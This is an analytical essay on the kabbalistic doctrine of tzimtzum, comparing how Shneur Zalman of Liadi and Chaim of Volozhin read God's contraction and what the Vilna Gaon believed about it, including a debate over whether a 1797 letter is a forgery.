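God hid himself so that he could be king. Vital had already argued that a lord without servants cannot be called a lord. Shneur Zalman quotes the saying that there is no king without a nation, and adds that the subjects have to be strangers. A king's children do not count, however many he has, because they are part of him, and his ministers are too close. Shneur Zalman connects the Hebrew word for "nation", *am*, with a word for coals whose fire has dimmed. The Steinsaltz Center's commentary explains that this need for others applies only to kingship, since a man can be good even when he has nobody to be good to but cannot be a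 king alone.

God therefore hides so that there can be creatures who feel separate from him and can accept his rule as outsiders. Shneur Zalman credits this to Malkhut, God's attribute of kingship, from which space and time also come. If God withdrew that attribute, the world would return to its source and no longer exist as a world.

The treatise takes its framework from a remark in the Zohar about the Shema, the declaration that the Lord is one. The Zohar calls this declaration the higher unity, and it calls the worshippers' response, "Blessed be the name of his glorious kingdom forever and ever", the lower unity. Shneur Zalman explains the higher unity as the world as it exists in its source, where space and time are still inside God's kingship, which is one with him, and have no more identity than light inside the sun. The lower unity is God's presence in the world as creatures know it,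 filling space and time although he is beyond both. Some prayer books show the distinction by interleaving the letters of Havayah with those of Adonai ("Lord"), the name associated with kingship. Havayah's letters come first for the higher unity, and Adonai's come first for the lower.

God is one in both cases, which differ in whether the world still appears as a world. According to the Steinsaltz Center's commentary, human beings cannot do without the lower unity, because everything they think and do happens in space and time, and they could not reach a God who was absent from these.

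Shneur Zalman concludes from a verse in Malachi, "I the Lord have not changed," that God is as alone now as he was before he created the world. This answers all four difficulties that Ergas had found in a literal withdrawal, since on Shneur Zalman's account God never left a place, divided, acquired an edge or changed. But Emden had said that a God who still fills all of reality has not created anything else, and Shneur Zalman comes close to agreeing with him. Steinsaltz's comparison with a man who folds his arms in different ways points to the same conclusion, because each position hides one arm behind the other but produces nothing new.

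### The argument from God's knowledge

Later in chapter 7 Shneur Zalman turns on the literalists, whom he does not name. He thought that their belief in providence ruled out their belief that God's essence had left the world:

1. God knows every creature in this world and governs it. The literalists agree.
2. Knowing creatures adds nothing to God, because otherwise he would have parts and would change.
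3. He must therefore know them by knowing himself, and his knowledge is identical with his essence.
4. His knowledge extends to this world, so his essence is in this world.

The third step comes from Maimonides, who wrote in his code of Jewish law that God is the knower, the known and the knowledge. *Lessons in Tanya* contrasts this with a person, who has a soul before he learns anything. What he learns is added to his soul, so he and his knowledge form a compound. Nothing can be added to God in this way. He knows the smallest worm in the sea by knowing himself, since the worm comes from him.

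The Steinsaltz Center's commentary remarks that it is hard to tell where Maimonides stops and Shneur Zalman begins in this passage. The difference matters because Maimonides did not take the fourth step. He held that God knows all things by knowing himself, because they all depend on him, but a thing can depend on a cause that is not located inside it. An astronomer does not have to be in the sun to know about it, and God's knowledge could be identical with God without being wherever the known thing is.

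Shneur Zalman closes this gap with continuous creation. When a person thinks of a table, his mind surrounds only an image of it, but God's thought surrounds the table itself, because that thought brings the table into existence and keeps it there. So God's knowledge is at work in the table, and if his knowledge is his essence, as Maimonides held, his essence is there too.

A literalist could reject Maimonides' doctrine that God is his own knowledge. According to *Lessons in Tanya*, a number of Torah scholars sharply disagreed with him, arguing that even the word "knower" limits an infinite God. Chabad also restricts the doctrine, holding that it applies only after the light has passed through many contractions and entered the vessels of Emanation, the highest of the four worlds. In chapter 9 Shneur Zalman writes that wisdom, the highest human faculty, ranks no higher for God than physical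 action.

This restriction weakens his argument. Ricchi's claim was about the first contraction, which happened far above Emanation. If God and his knowledge are identical only from Emanation downward, the argument shows that whatever of God entered those vessels also reaches the stone. Ricchi could accept that, since he believed the ray reached the stone. A Chabad reader will reply that the attributes in Emanation are completely united with the infinite light, so the light goes wherever they go. But Ricchi denied that the infinite light is in the world, so this reply assumes much of what the argument was meant to prove.

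The literalist could instead accept Maimonides and deny the second support, saying that God sustains the stone through the ray, which comes from his essence without being his essence. He still has to explain how God's power can be separate from God without dividing him. Shneur Zalman's argument is strongest here. It raises a problem for anyone who accepts both that God is perfectly simple and that he has left the world while continuing to govern it, though it does not prove that God is in the stone.

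It is not a problem for a literalist who thinks that only the light withdrew, because he already accepts that God's essence is in the vacated space.

The literalist can also reply that we don't understand how God knows things. Maimonides said that people can neither express nor grasp how God knows, and Shneur Zalman repeats this, adding that they can only take it on faith. If so, it is hard to be certain what God's way of knowing implies about where he is.

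Schneerson largely conceded this. Chassidisher Derher's *Reality* (2020), an article in a Chabad magazine, reports a conversation at a festival meal in autumn 1970, in which he objected to calling the literalists mistaken because great rabbis, including Ricchi, had been literalists. He said that logic applies only to what came after the contraction, so it cannot show that God was unable to limit himself. He cited the Rashba, a medieval Spanish rabbi who held that God can do even what is logically impossible. The standard example is the ark, which stood in the Holy of Holies but took up none of its space.

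Schneerson said that Ricchi exposed himself to Shneur Zalman's objection by reasoning about what befits a king. If Ricchi had said only that the withdrawal was true and beyond logic, Shneur Zalman would have had no argument to answer. Schneerson thought that Shneur Zalman knew from the Baal Shem Tov's tradition that the figurative reading was right, and supplied the proofs afterwards. Schneerson was speaking on a festival, when Jewish law forbids writing and recording, so the wording depends on memory, but the magazine says that Schneerson made the point about logic on several occasions.

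### Presence that nobody can detect

An article in A Chassidisher Derher defends Shneur Zalman's other charge, that a literal withdrawal would be a bodily event. It first gives the literalists' case. The truth that two and two make four is not confined to any one town, but it is not in a table either and cannot move one. Ideas exist in minds, which can take them in, and not in feet. The literalists reasoned that an infinite light likewise cannot exist in a finite world, because a world that took it in would no longer be finite. When they said that God removed the light, they meant only that it belongs to a higher realm.

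Chabad thinkers reply that being too exalted to be present in a place would itself be a limit. A body is confined to its location and an idea to its realm, but a God without limits must be fully present in the lowest realm as well as the highest.

This reply requires an unusual sense of "present", in which God can be somewhere without making any difference there. As the article itself says, anything else that enters a place makes some difference, and if a room is still dark, light has not come in. Literalists think that an infinite light no creature registers is absent, while Chabad thinkers say it is still there. Experience could not settle the disagreement, just as it could not reveal the withdrawal that Ricchi believed in.

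Chapter 7 also makes a comparison relevant to Ricchi's worry about base places. A soul suffers when its body feels blows, cold or fire, but the world does not affect the God who fills it in this way. The comparison does not settle whether being in such places is beneath God's dignity. According to A Chassidisher Derher, Schneerson admitted that God's presence in a place of idol worship is a very difficult question, and that he had found nobody who could explain it logically.

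### Illusory walls and a teacher's reserve

The Baal Shem Tov taught this idea through a story decades before the *Tanya*. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Vilna Gaon in the Eyes of the Chassidim* quotes the story along with the question that prompted it. According to the Zohar, angels carry Israel's prayers upward from one heavenly palace to the next, but another part of the same literature says that no place is empty of God. The question is why God would need these messengers if he is already beside the worshipper.

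In the story, a king surrounds himself with illusory walls and gates and promises a great reward to anyone who reaches him. Some people stop at the first gate and others go further. Only the king's son, with great effort, reaches him and sees that nothing had ever separated him from his father. The Baal Shem Tov's moral is that every motion and thought comes from God, and that whoever knows this no longer faces a barrier.

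Shneur Zalman goes further than the parable, in which the walls are unreal but the son is real and separate from his father. In the *Tanya* the son's separate existence is itself one of the walls, which raises the objection that an illusion needs somebody to see it. The parable also gives no clear reason for the walls except to make people try harder. Shneur Zalman answers that without them the king would have no subjects.

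Ross describes a comparison that gives the hiding a more constructive purpose. A teacher who knows far more than his pupil conceals most of his knowledge so that the pupil can take in a limited part of it. The teacher forgets nothing, but he couldn't teach the pupil without holding back. Similarly, God's concealment lets finite creatures have a life of their own.

But the pupil really does receive less than the teacher knows. A literalist who believes that only the light withdrew could use the same comparison, with the teacher's mind as God's essence and the lesson as the light. The comparison also assumes a pupil who existed before the lesson, whereas God's concealment is supposed to explain how created beings exist at all.

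### Bittul, the religious aim

If people are separate from God only in their own eyes, the natural religious task is to see through the separation. Chabad calls this *bittul*, "nullification". Shneur Zalman read the opening of his verse, "Know this day and take it to heart", as a command to reflect on this until it changes how a person sees. Ross describes the aim as overcoming the sense of separate existence and merging with God's unity as far as possible. People pursue this through Torah study and the commandments, which join spirit to matter, so the work takes place in the ordinary world.

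This view changes how a person treats small events. A Chassidisher Derher quotes a teaching in the Baal Shem Tov's name that someone who is praying and hears a non-Jew talking should ask why God arranged it. He should conclude that the divine Presence is in the speaker's mouth, urging the listener to concentrate harder. Someone who believes only in providence could say that God arranged the interruption, but not that God was in the speaker.

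Complete nullification would defeat the purpose of the hiding, because a king needs subjects who are separate from him. So *bittul* has to be something a separate creature keeps doing, and Ross's qualifier "as far as possible" is part of the doctrine.

In a letter from January 1949, collected in *I Will Write It In Their Hearts*, Schneerson describes such a person as a simple servant who has no sense of himself. The servant regards a biblical commandment, a rabbinic one and the preparation for either as equally his master's will. He still applies the stricter rule in cases of doubt about biblical law and the more lenient one in rabbinic cases, but only because his master wants the difference observed. This helps address the danger that people who believe everything is God will stop distinguishing the permitted from the forbidden, because the servant keeps the distinctions even though he has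 given up his own reasons for them.

### Only the lowest level of the light

In chapter 7 Shneur Zalman says that God hid the infinite light and did not remove his essence. His successors in Chabad narrowed the contraction further. They said that the hiding never affected the source of the light, and that within the light it affected only the lowest of the levels that existed before the contraction. In a letter from the 1940s that A Chassidisher Derher translates, Schneerson asks his correspondent to imagine standing next to Moses at Sinai, where he would feel utterly nullified. Schneerson says that the source of the light is present here and now exactly as it was at Sinai.

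The refinement protects God's essence even from concealment, but it conflicts with Vital's description of the original light as simple and equal throughout, since such a light should not have a lowest level. In his 1949 letter to a correspondent who had noticed this conflict, Schneerson answered that "simple" is a relative term. In medieval physics, the four elements are simple compared with the bodies they make up, but compound compared with the formless matter beneath them. The light is likewise simple compared with everything after the contraction. Compared with God's essence, it has at least two aspects, the light itself and the power of its source within it, and only the essence is absolutely simple.

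This brings Chabad closer to ibn Tabul, in whose account the infinite light was also not quite simple, and to the literalist Elyashiv, who confined the contraction to the lowest aspect of Ein Sof. It raises another difficulty, because levels require something to divide them, and before the contraction there was nothing except God and his name. Schneerson raised this question in a note to the same letter but wrote that this was not the place to explain it.

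## Chaim of Volozhin's view: one truth from God's side, another from ours

Chaim of Volozhin, the Vilna Gaon's leading pupil, agreed with Shneur Zalman that creation changed nothing in God, but he did not want people to live by that truth. According to Fraenkel, he told his son on his deathbed in 1821 to publish *Nefesh ha-Chaim* as soon as possible. The book went to print three years later. Its third part, Gate III, contains his account of the contraction.

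In 1913 Mordechai Teitelbaum, a biographer of Shneur Zalman, claimed that Chaim had studied the *Tanya* closely, adopted its view of the contraction almost completely and even borrowed its wording. Teitelbaum listed parallels between the two men's writings, and Yosef Avivi remarks that Hasidim and scholars have been adding to the list ever since.

The most striking parallel is in chapter 4, where Chaim writes that even now, after creating the worlds, God fills every world, place and creature equally, and that the words "there is no other" are literally true. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Theological Dispute with Practical Implications*, a Chabad quarterly quoted this passage to show how close Chaim had come to Shneur Zalman, but left out the opening words, in which Chaim limits the claim to how things are from God's side (*mitzido*).

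Chaim gives the other half of the doctrine in chapter 5. God contracted his glory, "as it were", so that worlds and creatures could exist and some places could be pure and others foul. This is how things are from our side (*mitzideinu*), and he says all our obligations rest on it as "a law that cannot be breached".

### Equal presence and unequal worlds

Chaim opens Gate III with the old saying that God is the place of the world, and like Shneur Zalman he holds that the worlds exist only as long as God wills them. In chapter 4 (*Nefesh HaChayim, Gate III.4*, in Hebrew and English on Sefaria), he takes up a contradiction in his sources. The Zohar literature teaches that God fills all worlds equally, yet Luria's writings rank them. According to those writings, God is one with his attributes and even their vessels in the world of Emanation, but not in the three worlds below. Luria also distinguished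 between the worlds in discussing God's foreknowledge of human actions. The Bible calls God "most high" and says that he sits in heaven, phrases Chaim thinks nobody would be allowed to use if Scripture had not used them first. The rabbis counted ten ascending degrees of holiness.

Chaim answers that the equality holds from God's side and the ranking from ours. He cites the daily prayer that says God was the same before the world was created as he is now, in support of the view from God's side. Like Shneur Zalman, he also cites Malachi's "I the Lord have not changed", but he adds that the divine name in the verse is Havayah. He takes this name to mean God as he is from his own side, and Elohim to mean God as creatures know him. Shneur Zalman used the same two names for a light and the shield that covers it.

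The two men also disagreed about the ray. As Ross explains, Shneur Zalman thought that the light sustaining our world differs in kind from the infinite light it comes from. Chaim thought that the ray itself has no levels, and that creatures see a descending series only because of how they perceive it. In the *Tanya*, a stone really receives less life-force than an angel, whereas for Chaim even that difference exists only from our side. If Ross is right, Chaim, the Mitnaged, took the contraction less literally than Shneur Zalman, the Hasid.

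### Why Chaim keeps both

In chapter 11, Chaim describes the worlds as existing in their own right, so he does not treat our side as an error. Seforim Library's *Nefesh HaChaim* compares God to the soul, which spreads to every point of the body while the body still exists. In the same way, God is the soul of the worlds and they still exist. Chaim immediately adds that this is how we understand the matter; from God's side, the worlds are nothing.

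He finds both truths in the Shema. The first line declares God's complete unity, and so affirms that nothing else exists. The next line, "Blessed be the name of his glorious kingdom", praises God for ruling over other things. The rabbis had compared this second line, which Jews usually say in a whisper, to the dregs of a pot that a king's daughter craves and her servants bring her in secret.

Chaim asks why anyone would compare such high praise to dregs. His simpler answer is that a human king would not be flattered to hear that he rules over ants and gnats. His deeper answer is that the second line seems to contradict the first. God still wants to hear it, because people understand him and keep his commandments from our side. They say it quietly because they have just declared that the worlds are nothing.

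Shneur Zalman had used the same two lines for his higher and lower unities, and the two schemes are very similar. He and Chaim disagree mainly about what people should do with the higher truth.

### Warmth from the embers

In chapter 6 Chaim says that people are neither able nor allowed to work out how God fills all places equally. The ban has a purpose because people can try even if they cannot succeed, and Chaim was worried about how they would behave after trying. In chapter 8 he warns that a person who bases his conduct on the idea that God fills all places equally could easily come to act against the laws of the Torah.

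Ross reports that Chaim of Volozhin compared awareness of God's side to burning embers. From a distance it warms a person's devotion, but anyone who goes too close risks being consumed. The Mishnah similarly tells people to warm themselves at the fire of the sages but beware of their coals.

Chaim printed the idea despite its danger, and in chapter 3 he complains that the secret is already out. He writes that fools say every place and every thing is completely divine, and that even boys base their conduct on it. Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi who has lectured on Gate III, connects Chaim's decision to discuss the secret with the phrase "a time to act", from a verse in Psalms that the rabbis used to justify exceptional measures.

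The comparison with embers also explains why Chaim recommends the thought in some circumstances. Yeshivat Har Etzion notes that he advises a learned elite to reflect on God's side occasionally, especially while saying the Shema and praying. In chapter 12 he goes further and retells a Talmudic story in which a woman tried to bewitch Rabbi Chanina by taking dust from under his feet. Chanina told her to go ahead, because there is nothing besides God. Chaim explains that Chanina had fixed in his heart that no other power exists, and was not relying on his own merits. He recommends the same thought as a remedy against any hostile force. It freed Chanina from fear without leading him to break any law.

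Chaim also describes people who saw more. At Sinai, he suggests, the Israelites' perception became so pure that someone would have had to tell them that physical objects exist. Abraham called himself dust and ashes, which are still something, but Moses asked "what are we?", as though nothing existed. Yet God refused even Moses when he asked to see how God fills the whole earth, so an ordinary person who claims to see it is claiming more than Moses achieved.

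### Torah in foul places

Chaim's fear is easiest to understand from the rule against studying Torah in filthy places. Sefaria's *Drisha, Orach Chayim 85.1*, part of a commentary on a medieval law code, cites the Talmud's ruling that a person may think about Torah anywhere except in a bathhouse or a privy. The ban does not apply to someone who knows his studies so well that they come to mind against his will. The Talmud uses this exception to excuse Rabbi Elazar son of Rabbi Shimon, who had stated a ruling in a privy.

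Some medieval authorities considered reciting Torah in filthy alleys an exceptionally grave offence. Sefaria's *Drisha, Orach Chayim 88.1* records their view that whoever does so has "despised the word of the Lord". Being cut off from the people atones for other sins that carry that penalty, but here the guilt remains. The same passage distinguishes filth from ritual impurity. A person who has become impure by touching something may study as long as he and the place are clean.

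If God fills the alley as completely as the study hall, reciting a verse there seems acceptable. A Hasid might even say that the alley is where people most need to remember God. Abraham treats these alleys as central to the dispute. In his account, the Hasidim thought people should act in every area of life because God is present in all of them, while the Lithuanian Mitnagdim thought people should keep away from some areas.

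Chaim answers with a rabbinic comparison between God in the world and the soul in the body. The soul spreads through every limb, including those full of dirt, and stays pure. God likewise fills foul places, and his holiness does not change. This answers Ricchi's worry about contamination without removing God from the dunghill. The law forbids studying Torah in the alley because, from our side, places differ, and the commandments are addressed to us, not because God needs protection from dirt.

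This is a good answer, and the rule supports it. Whether an act is an insult depends on what it means among people, not on whether it does damage. A guest who wipes his boots on his host's letter insults the host, even if the host has a copy. The biblical law about the camp also gives God's presence there as the reason for keeping it clean. So the belief that God is in the alley does not by itself permit anyone to study there, and it could even make the disrespect worse. It would permit study there only if people should treat all places as equal because they are equal to God, and Chaim rejects that assumption.

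### Eating, work and talk

Early Hasidic teachers gave him reason to worry about it. Yaakov Yosef of Polnoye, a close pupil of the Baal Shem Tov, taught that because nothing is separate from God, a perfect man can unite the heavenly powers through eating, drinking, sex, business and ordinary conversation. *Degel Machaneh Efraim*, by the Baal Shem Tov's grandson, lists crafts and trade alongside prayer and Torah as ways of raising things to God, if people do them with understanding.

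Yeshivat Har Etzion describes the boldest form of this idea. An old midrash says that nobody could tell whether God prefers the deeds of the righteous or those of the wicked. The Baal Shem Tov explained that the "deeds of the wicked" are everyday acts such as eating, not sins. Yaakov Yosef concluded that God prefers such acts, when done by a righteous person who is close to God, to commandments performed without that closeness. Nachum of Chernobyl similarly argued that because God created everything through the Torah, the Torah must be in everything, so a man discussing business can be occupied with Torah.

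If an act's value comes from closeness to God, the details of the law start to seem optional. The lecturer mentions Hasidim who prayed after the proper time, and a story about the brothers Elimelekh and Zusha eating a Sabbath meal in the middle of the week. Chaim thought the day of the meal mattered as well as the feeling, just as the place matters for study, even if a Sabbath meal might feel as holy on a Tuesday. He thought that someone who stopped believing in such differences would eventually stop keeping commandments that depend on them.

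Shneur Zalman's own teaching does not support this. In Steinsaltz Center's *Likutei Amarim, Chapter 8*, from the first part of the *Tanya*, he considers a man who unknowingly eats forbidden food, intending to use its energy to serve God, and then does use it to pray and study. The food's life-force still does not rise into his prayers, as it would if the food were permitted. Neither his good intentions nor God's presence everywhere makes the food acceptable. In another passage of the *Tanya*, published by Sefaria, he assigns any word or thought not directed to God to the "other side", the realm opposed to holiness. On this view, God's presence during a chat about prices does not make the chat holy.

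So a person can believe that God is in everything and still keep the law strictly. Chaim's fear is best understood as a prediction about what most people would do with the belief, which is hard to assess. The Har Etzion lecturer declines to say whether events justified it. Fraenkel thinks Chaim was writing for people on the edges of Hasidism who were bending the law to get closer to God, not against the movement's leaders. This reading fits the complaint about fools and boys better than it fits a direct attack on the *Tanya*.

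### "Know this day", and two phrases from the Zohar

Chaim and Shneur Zalman's disagreement over contemplation is clearest in their readings of Deuteronomy 4:39, "Know this day and take it to heart" that there is no other. Shneur Zalman read the verse as a command to contemplate God's unity. Chaim emphasised the word "heart" and argued that Moses was asking for a general awareness held in the heart, not inviting anyone to investigate how there can be no other.

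The opening word, "know", favours Shneur Zalman, since it seems to mean more than having a vague impression. But in the next verse Moses tells Israel to keep God's statutes and commandments, so Chaim could reply that whatever Moses wanted people to know, he expected it to support the law. The speech is mainly about not worshipping other gods, so neither reading is its obvious sense.

They also used the Zohar's two phrases for God's relation to the world in nearly opposite ways, as Naor points out:

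| Phrase | Shneur Zalman | Chaim of Volozhin |
|---|---|---|
| God "fills all worlds" | The life-force inside each creature, which God reduces to fit it | God's equal presence everywhere, as it is from his side |
| God "surrounds all worlds" | An unreduced power, equal everywhere, which creatures cannot perceive | God as we meet him from our side, in a world of unequal places |

Each usage has some merit. If God fills a place completely, he leaves no room for anything else, which suits Chaim's account of God's side. "Surrounding" suggests that God is beyond the world, which is how people usually experience him. In a passage translated by Chabad of Rochester, Shneur Zalman had to warn his readers that "surrounding" does not mean God is absent from the worlds.

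Naor reports that Shlomo Fisher, a Jerusalem rabbi, considered the reversal a matter of words. This is right for God's equal and hidden presence, since Shneur Zalman's "surrounding" and Chaim's "filling" mean much the same thing. Their difference over what creatures encounter is harder to reduce to wording. Shneur Zalman thought that God reaches a creature as a divine life inside it, whereas Chaim thought that people meet a God who stands over a world distinct from him.

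The difference affects whether people can expect to notice God's presence. Sefaria's *Mekor Mayim Chayim on Baal Shem Tov, Vayechi 2* quotes a Hasidic teaching that this presence is plain to the senses. Everything has some taste, smell, beauty or other quality, and if a person mentally removes the physical part, what remains is the life of the Creator in that thing. Chaim draws the opposite conclusion from the senses because they show us many separate things. He considers God's presence in all of them a secret. Naor quotes Eizik of Homel, a Hasidic pupil of Shneur Zalman, who wrote that all Hasidim believe that "All is God", while the Mitnagdim hold this belief only in a very concealed way.

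### Can our side bind us?

A critic of Chaim can argue that if God's side is the whole truth, the commandments rest on a mistake. They depend on differences between places, times and foods, and from God's side none of these differences exist. People would then have no more reason to keep the commandments than drivers have to take a detour around a landslide that never happened, and the ban on thinking about the matter would only stop them from discovering the mistake.

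The Har Etzion lecturer replies that for Chaim our side is real, not an illusion, and that the relation between the two sides is paradoxical. But calling both sides real does not explain why we should act on ours when they conflict.

A better reply is that, from God's side, neither the alley nor the student who wants to study in it exists apart from God, so there is nobody to exempt from the law. From our side, the alley is filthy and the law applies. When the student says, "All places are equal, so I may study here," he takes the equality from God's side but takes himself and the alley from ours. The landslide is different because a driver who learns the truth about it still exists and still has somewhere to go.

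Chaim's text supports this reply. In chapter 5, the same contraction makes room for both creatures and the differences between places, so a person cannot accept his own existence while dismissing those differences. The reply also answers part of Elyashiv's later objection, because the thief, the owner, the stolen goods and the law against theft all belong to our side.

The critic may answer that people can refuse to take our side seriously. A chess player cannot move a pawn backwards just because all the squares are made of the same wood, but he can stop playing. Chaim has to reply that creatures cannot leave their side in this way, so it matters that he calls us unable, as well as forbidden, to grasp God's side. His own account of Sinai complicates this reply, since the Israelites there came close to seeing God's side. But he describes that as the moment when they received the commandments,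 so he clearly did not think that seeing God's side would release anyone from them.

Ross's analysis weakens the argument that the law can be set aside because God's side is the whole truth. She argues that what people call God's side is still a description creatures make from their own perspective, while the reality itself is beyond words. Chaim says something similar in chapter 11, where even the name Havayah refers to God only as he is connected with the worlds, and no name refers to the Infinite apart from them. A person who gives up the law for the sake of God's side is therefore acting on a human idea of it.

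This shows that nobody can appeal to God's side to escape an obligation, but it does not explain how we can exist to have a side if, from God's side, nothing exists besides him.

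## What the Vilna Gaon believed and whether the two camps disagreed

Chaim of Volozhin, the Vilna Gaon's leading pupil, read the contraction figuratively. If he learned this reading from the Gaon, then the Gaon fought the Hasidim while agreeing with them that God had never left the world. Otherwise, the Mitnagdim's theology changed within a generation. The Gaon's own writings do little to settle which is true. According to Fraenkel, the Gaon never used the phrase *tzimtzum ki-peshuto*, and much of what later writers say about his view comes from his opponents or from kabbalists born decades after his death.

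### The Gaon's letters against the Hasidim

In 1772 the Gaon's complaints about the Hasidim were mainly the familiar ones about conduct. His *Epistle against the Hasidim* adds that they stopped in the middle of their prayers to joke. He could have made these complaints whatever he thought about tzimtzum.

His letter of 1797 also contains the theological charge that the Hasidim say of every stick and stone, "These are your gods, Israel!", as the Israelites had said of the golden calf. *Introduction*, a Chabad.org essay on the origins of the quarrel, quotes this charge and traces it to a passage in *Tzavaat ha-Rivash* ("The Testament of the Baal Shem Tov"), a collection of Hasidic teachings from the early 1790s. According to the passage, there are holy sparks in everything, including wood, stones and even sins. Opponents burned the book in front of the synagogue in Vilna.

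The essay concludes from the 1797 letter that the Gaon considered it heresy to believe that God is present in ordinary things. But calling a stone a god is different from believing that God is present where the stone is. The Gaon's student Chaim of Volozhin believed that God fills every place equally, yet he also complained about fools who called everything completely divine. The Gaon could have written the letter while holding the same view.

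The Gaon also had a more immediate reason for alarm. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Kabbala, Sabbateanism and Chassidism*, he suspected the Hasidim of Sabbatian leanings and expected them to follow Jacob Frank, who claimed to be Shabbatai Tzvi reborn. Frank and many of his followers had converted to Christianity in 1759, after using the doctrine of fallen sparks to justify adultery and other sins. A rabbi who remembered this could be frightened by a book teaching that sins contain sparks, whatever his view of the contraction.

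### Shneur Zalman's letter of 1797

The claim that the Gaon replaced God's presence with providence comes from a letter under Shneur Zalman's name, also dated 1797. Shneur Zalman's followers in Vilna had asked him to calm the controversy, and he answered that trying was hopeless. He and an older colleague, Menachem Mendel of Vitebsk, had once tried to meet the Gaon, who refused to see them and left the city to escape the pressure.

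Shneur Zalman then explains what he thinks divides them, based on "what has been heard in our districts from his disciples" (Yeshivat Har Etzion's translation). According to these disciples, the Gaon thought it "outright heresy" to believe that God is really in lowly, earthly things, and he took the verse "the whole earth is full of his glory" to have the concealed meaning that God's providence extends everywhere.

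In a letter of the same year, which *Introduction* quotes, Shneur Zalman proposed settling the matter in writing. The Gaon would set out his objections and sign them, Shneur Zalman would write a signed reply, and both documents would go to sages near and far, who would decide by majority. The exchange never took place, so the Gaon never wrote the statement that might have answered the question.

Even if the letter is authentic, it is hearsay from an opponent. Shneur Zalman names none of the disciples. As Yeshivat Har Etzion points out, he portrays the Gaon as someone who investigates God with human reason and accepts only part of Luria's teaching as revelation. He had a reason to do so, because this portrayal allowed Hasidim to respect the Gaon's learning without accepting his judgment on mystical questions. The quoted passage also does not mention the contraction, and a commentator can take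 one verse to be about providence without believing that God withdrew from the world.

The letter attributed to Shneur Zalman may not be authentic. Fraenkel considers it a forgery and blames it for much of the confusion about the Gaon, and Naor also calls it spurious. It first appeared in Königsberg in 1858, as an appendix to *Matzref ha-Avodah*, an anonymous book that Fraenkel considers entirely forged. *Beit Rebbi*, a 1902 history of Chabad, reprinted the letter.

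The alleged forgery and the 1797 letter are almost certainly the same document. Fraenkel identifies the forgery as number 34 in the edition of Shneur Zalman's letters that Chabad's publishing house issued in 1987. Yeshivat Har Etzion takes its text from David Zvi Hillman's earlier collection, where it is number 56, so the letters have to be matched by their contents. In both, Shneur Zalman reports the Gaon's objection to Hasidic belief about God. If a second, genuine letter reported the same objection, Fraenkel would have had to deal with it too, since exposing the forgery alone would not have helped him.

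Fraenkel sets out his evidence that the letter is a forgery in the second volume of his study, and Naor's review adds no proof. Hillman and Chabad's publisher both included the letter in their collections, and Yeshivat Har Etzion treats it as genuine. The letter first appeared in a dubious book, sixty-one years after its supposed date, which is good reason to suspect it. But a forger might add a real letter to his book to make the rest more believable. The letter is therefore either worthless as evidence of the Gaon's view or a second-hand report of it.

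### The passage missing from the *Tanya*

Fraenkel and Naor agree that Shneur Zalman wrote the attack on literalists in the second part of the *Tanya*. He calls the literalists "wise men in their own eyes" but does not name them. His heirs kept the attack in manuscript for a century. It first appeared in print in 1900, in an edition that the Romm press of Vilna produced for Shalom Dov Baer Schneersohn, then head of the Lubavitch branch of Chabad.

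Naor thinks the passage was obviously left out because it was aimed at the Gaon. By 1900 nobody in Vilna was going to issue another ban, so Chabad could safely print the passage there.

Fraenkel replies that the missing section is several pages long and mostly repeats ideas from elsewhere in the *Tanya*. He argues that if a few insults had been the problem, Shneur Zalman could have removed only those. Fraenkel thinks the targets were Sabbatian kabbalists. Rabbinic literature applies the same insults to the wicked, and he doubts that Shneur Zalman would have applied them to Ricchi, whose *Mishnat Chasidim* the *Tanya* quotes twice. He also cites a letter Shneur Zalman wrote after his release from prison in 1798, urging his followers to stay silent in the face of controversy, and argues that Shneur Zalman would have been a hypocrite if he had mocked the Gaon.

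Naor replies that the passage is much too gentle for an attack on Sabbatians. Shneur Zalman asks God to forgive the literalists, whereas rabbis usually cursed Sabbatians. His pupil Aaron Horowitz was gentler still, writing that the literalists had erred from lack of understanding, not deliberately. The Mitnagdim also detested Sabbatians, so nobody would have needed to hide an attack on them.

Naor's explanation for the omission is better. Even without the insults, the passage would contain Shneur Zalman's argument that people who believe in providence cannot deny God's presence, and Mitnagdim might well have thought the argument was about them. Omitting the passage also fits his advice to stay silent.

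It is less clear that Shneur Zalman meant the Gaon. Ricchi had explained the saying "there is no place empty of him" to mean that no place lacks God's providence, which is the view the passage attacks. Naor suggests that Shneur Zalman could have liked Ricchi's popular digest and still thought him badly wrong about the contraction. In a 1933 book on Chabad, Chayim Yitzhak Bunin wrote that the passage referred to both Ricchi and the Gaon. Abraham Isaac Kook, the Ashkenazi chief rabbi in Palestine, asked him to retract this. Even if Bunin was right, the passage is evidence only of what Shneur Zalman thought the Gaon believed, and he may have relied on rumour.

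### What the Gaon wrote about the contraction

More direct evidence comes from some notes printed at the end of the Gaon's commentary on *Sifra di-Tzeniuta* ("The Book of Concealment"), a short and obscure part of the Zohar. Naor reports that the notes describe the contraction as figurative. If the Gaon wrote them, he was not a literalist in Ricchi's sense.

Elyashiv held that the Gaon read tzimtzum literally, and he doubted that the Gaon wrote the notes, which were evidence against that view. If he doubted them mainly because of their contents, his doubts are weak evidence about who wrote them.

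*Introduction*, which may be describing the same text, reports that the Gaon, in his most direct discussion of the contraction, explained it as a statement that God is infinite and beyond conception, not as an event in time and space. But he also called the ray that enters the created world "an extremely limited superintendence". The essay takes this to mean that God's transcendent self really left the world. That does not follow, because the phrase describes how much of God's government reaches creatures, not where God's essence is.

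Sedley claims that, for the Gaon, God's essence withdrew but his will stayed. A reader who commented on Sedley's post disagreed and quoted the opening of the Gaon's *Ten Principles*, where the Gaon states that the kabbalists, and the whole Torah, speak only of God's will, providence and actions, never of his essence.

If the quotation is accurate, the Gaon did not think Luria was talking about God's essence, so he cannot have thought Luria taught its withdrawal. The contraction would have to concern God's will or providence, which is nearly the reverse of Sedley's account. The phrase about the ray supports this interpretation, in which the contraction is the reduction of an infinite will to the small amount of government it gives a finite world.

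This is the most plausible reconstruction of what the Gaon thought the doctrine described, though it depends on two short quotations in other people's writings. His quoted words do not show whether he believed that God's essence is in the world. He could have left the essence out of his account without denying its presence, and his rule about the essence suggests that he may have refused on principle to discuss it.

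### Two traditions and a loyal pupil

Later kabbalists were more confident. According to Naor, the scholar Mordechai Pachter was struck to find that Chabad and Elyashiv both considered the Gaon a literalist. Chabad was describing an opponent's error, while Elyashiv was claiming a great authority for a doctrine he thought true. Agreement between sources with such opposite motives would normally carry some weight.

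Both witnesses are late. Elyashiv was born forty-four years after the Gaon died, and Shlomo Zalman Schneersohn of Kopyst, a Chabad leader who grouped the Gaon with Ricchi in a letter, was born thirty-three years after. The disputed letter was in print from 1858, so the Chabad tradition may partly depend on it.

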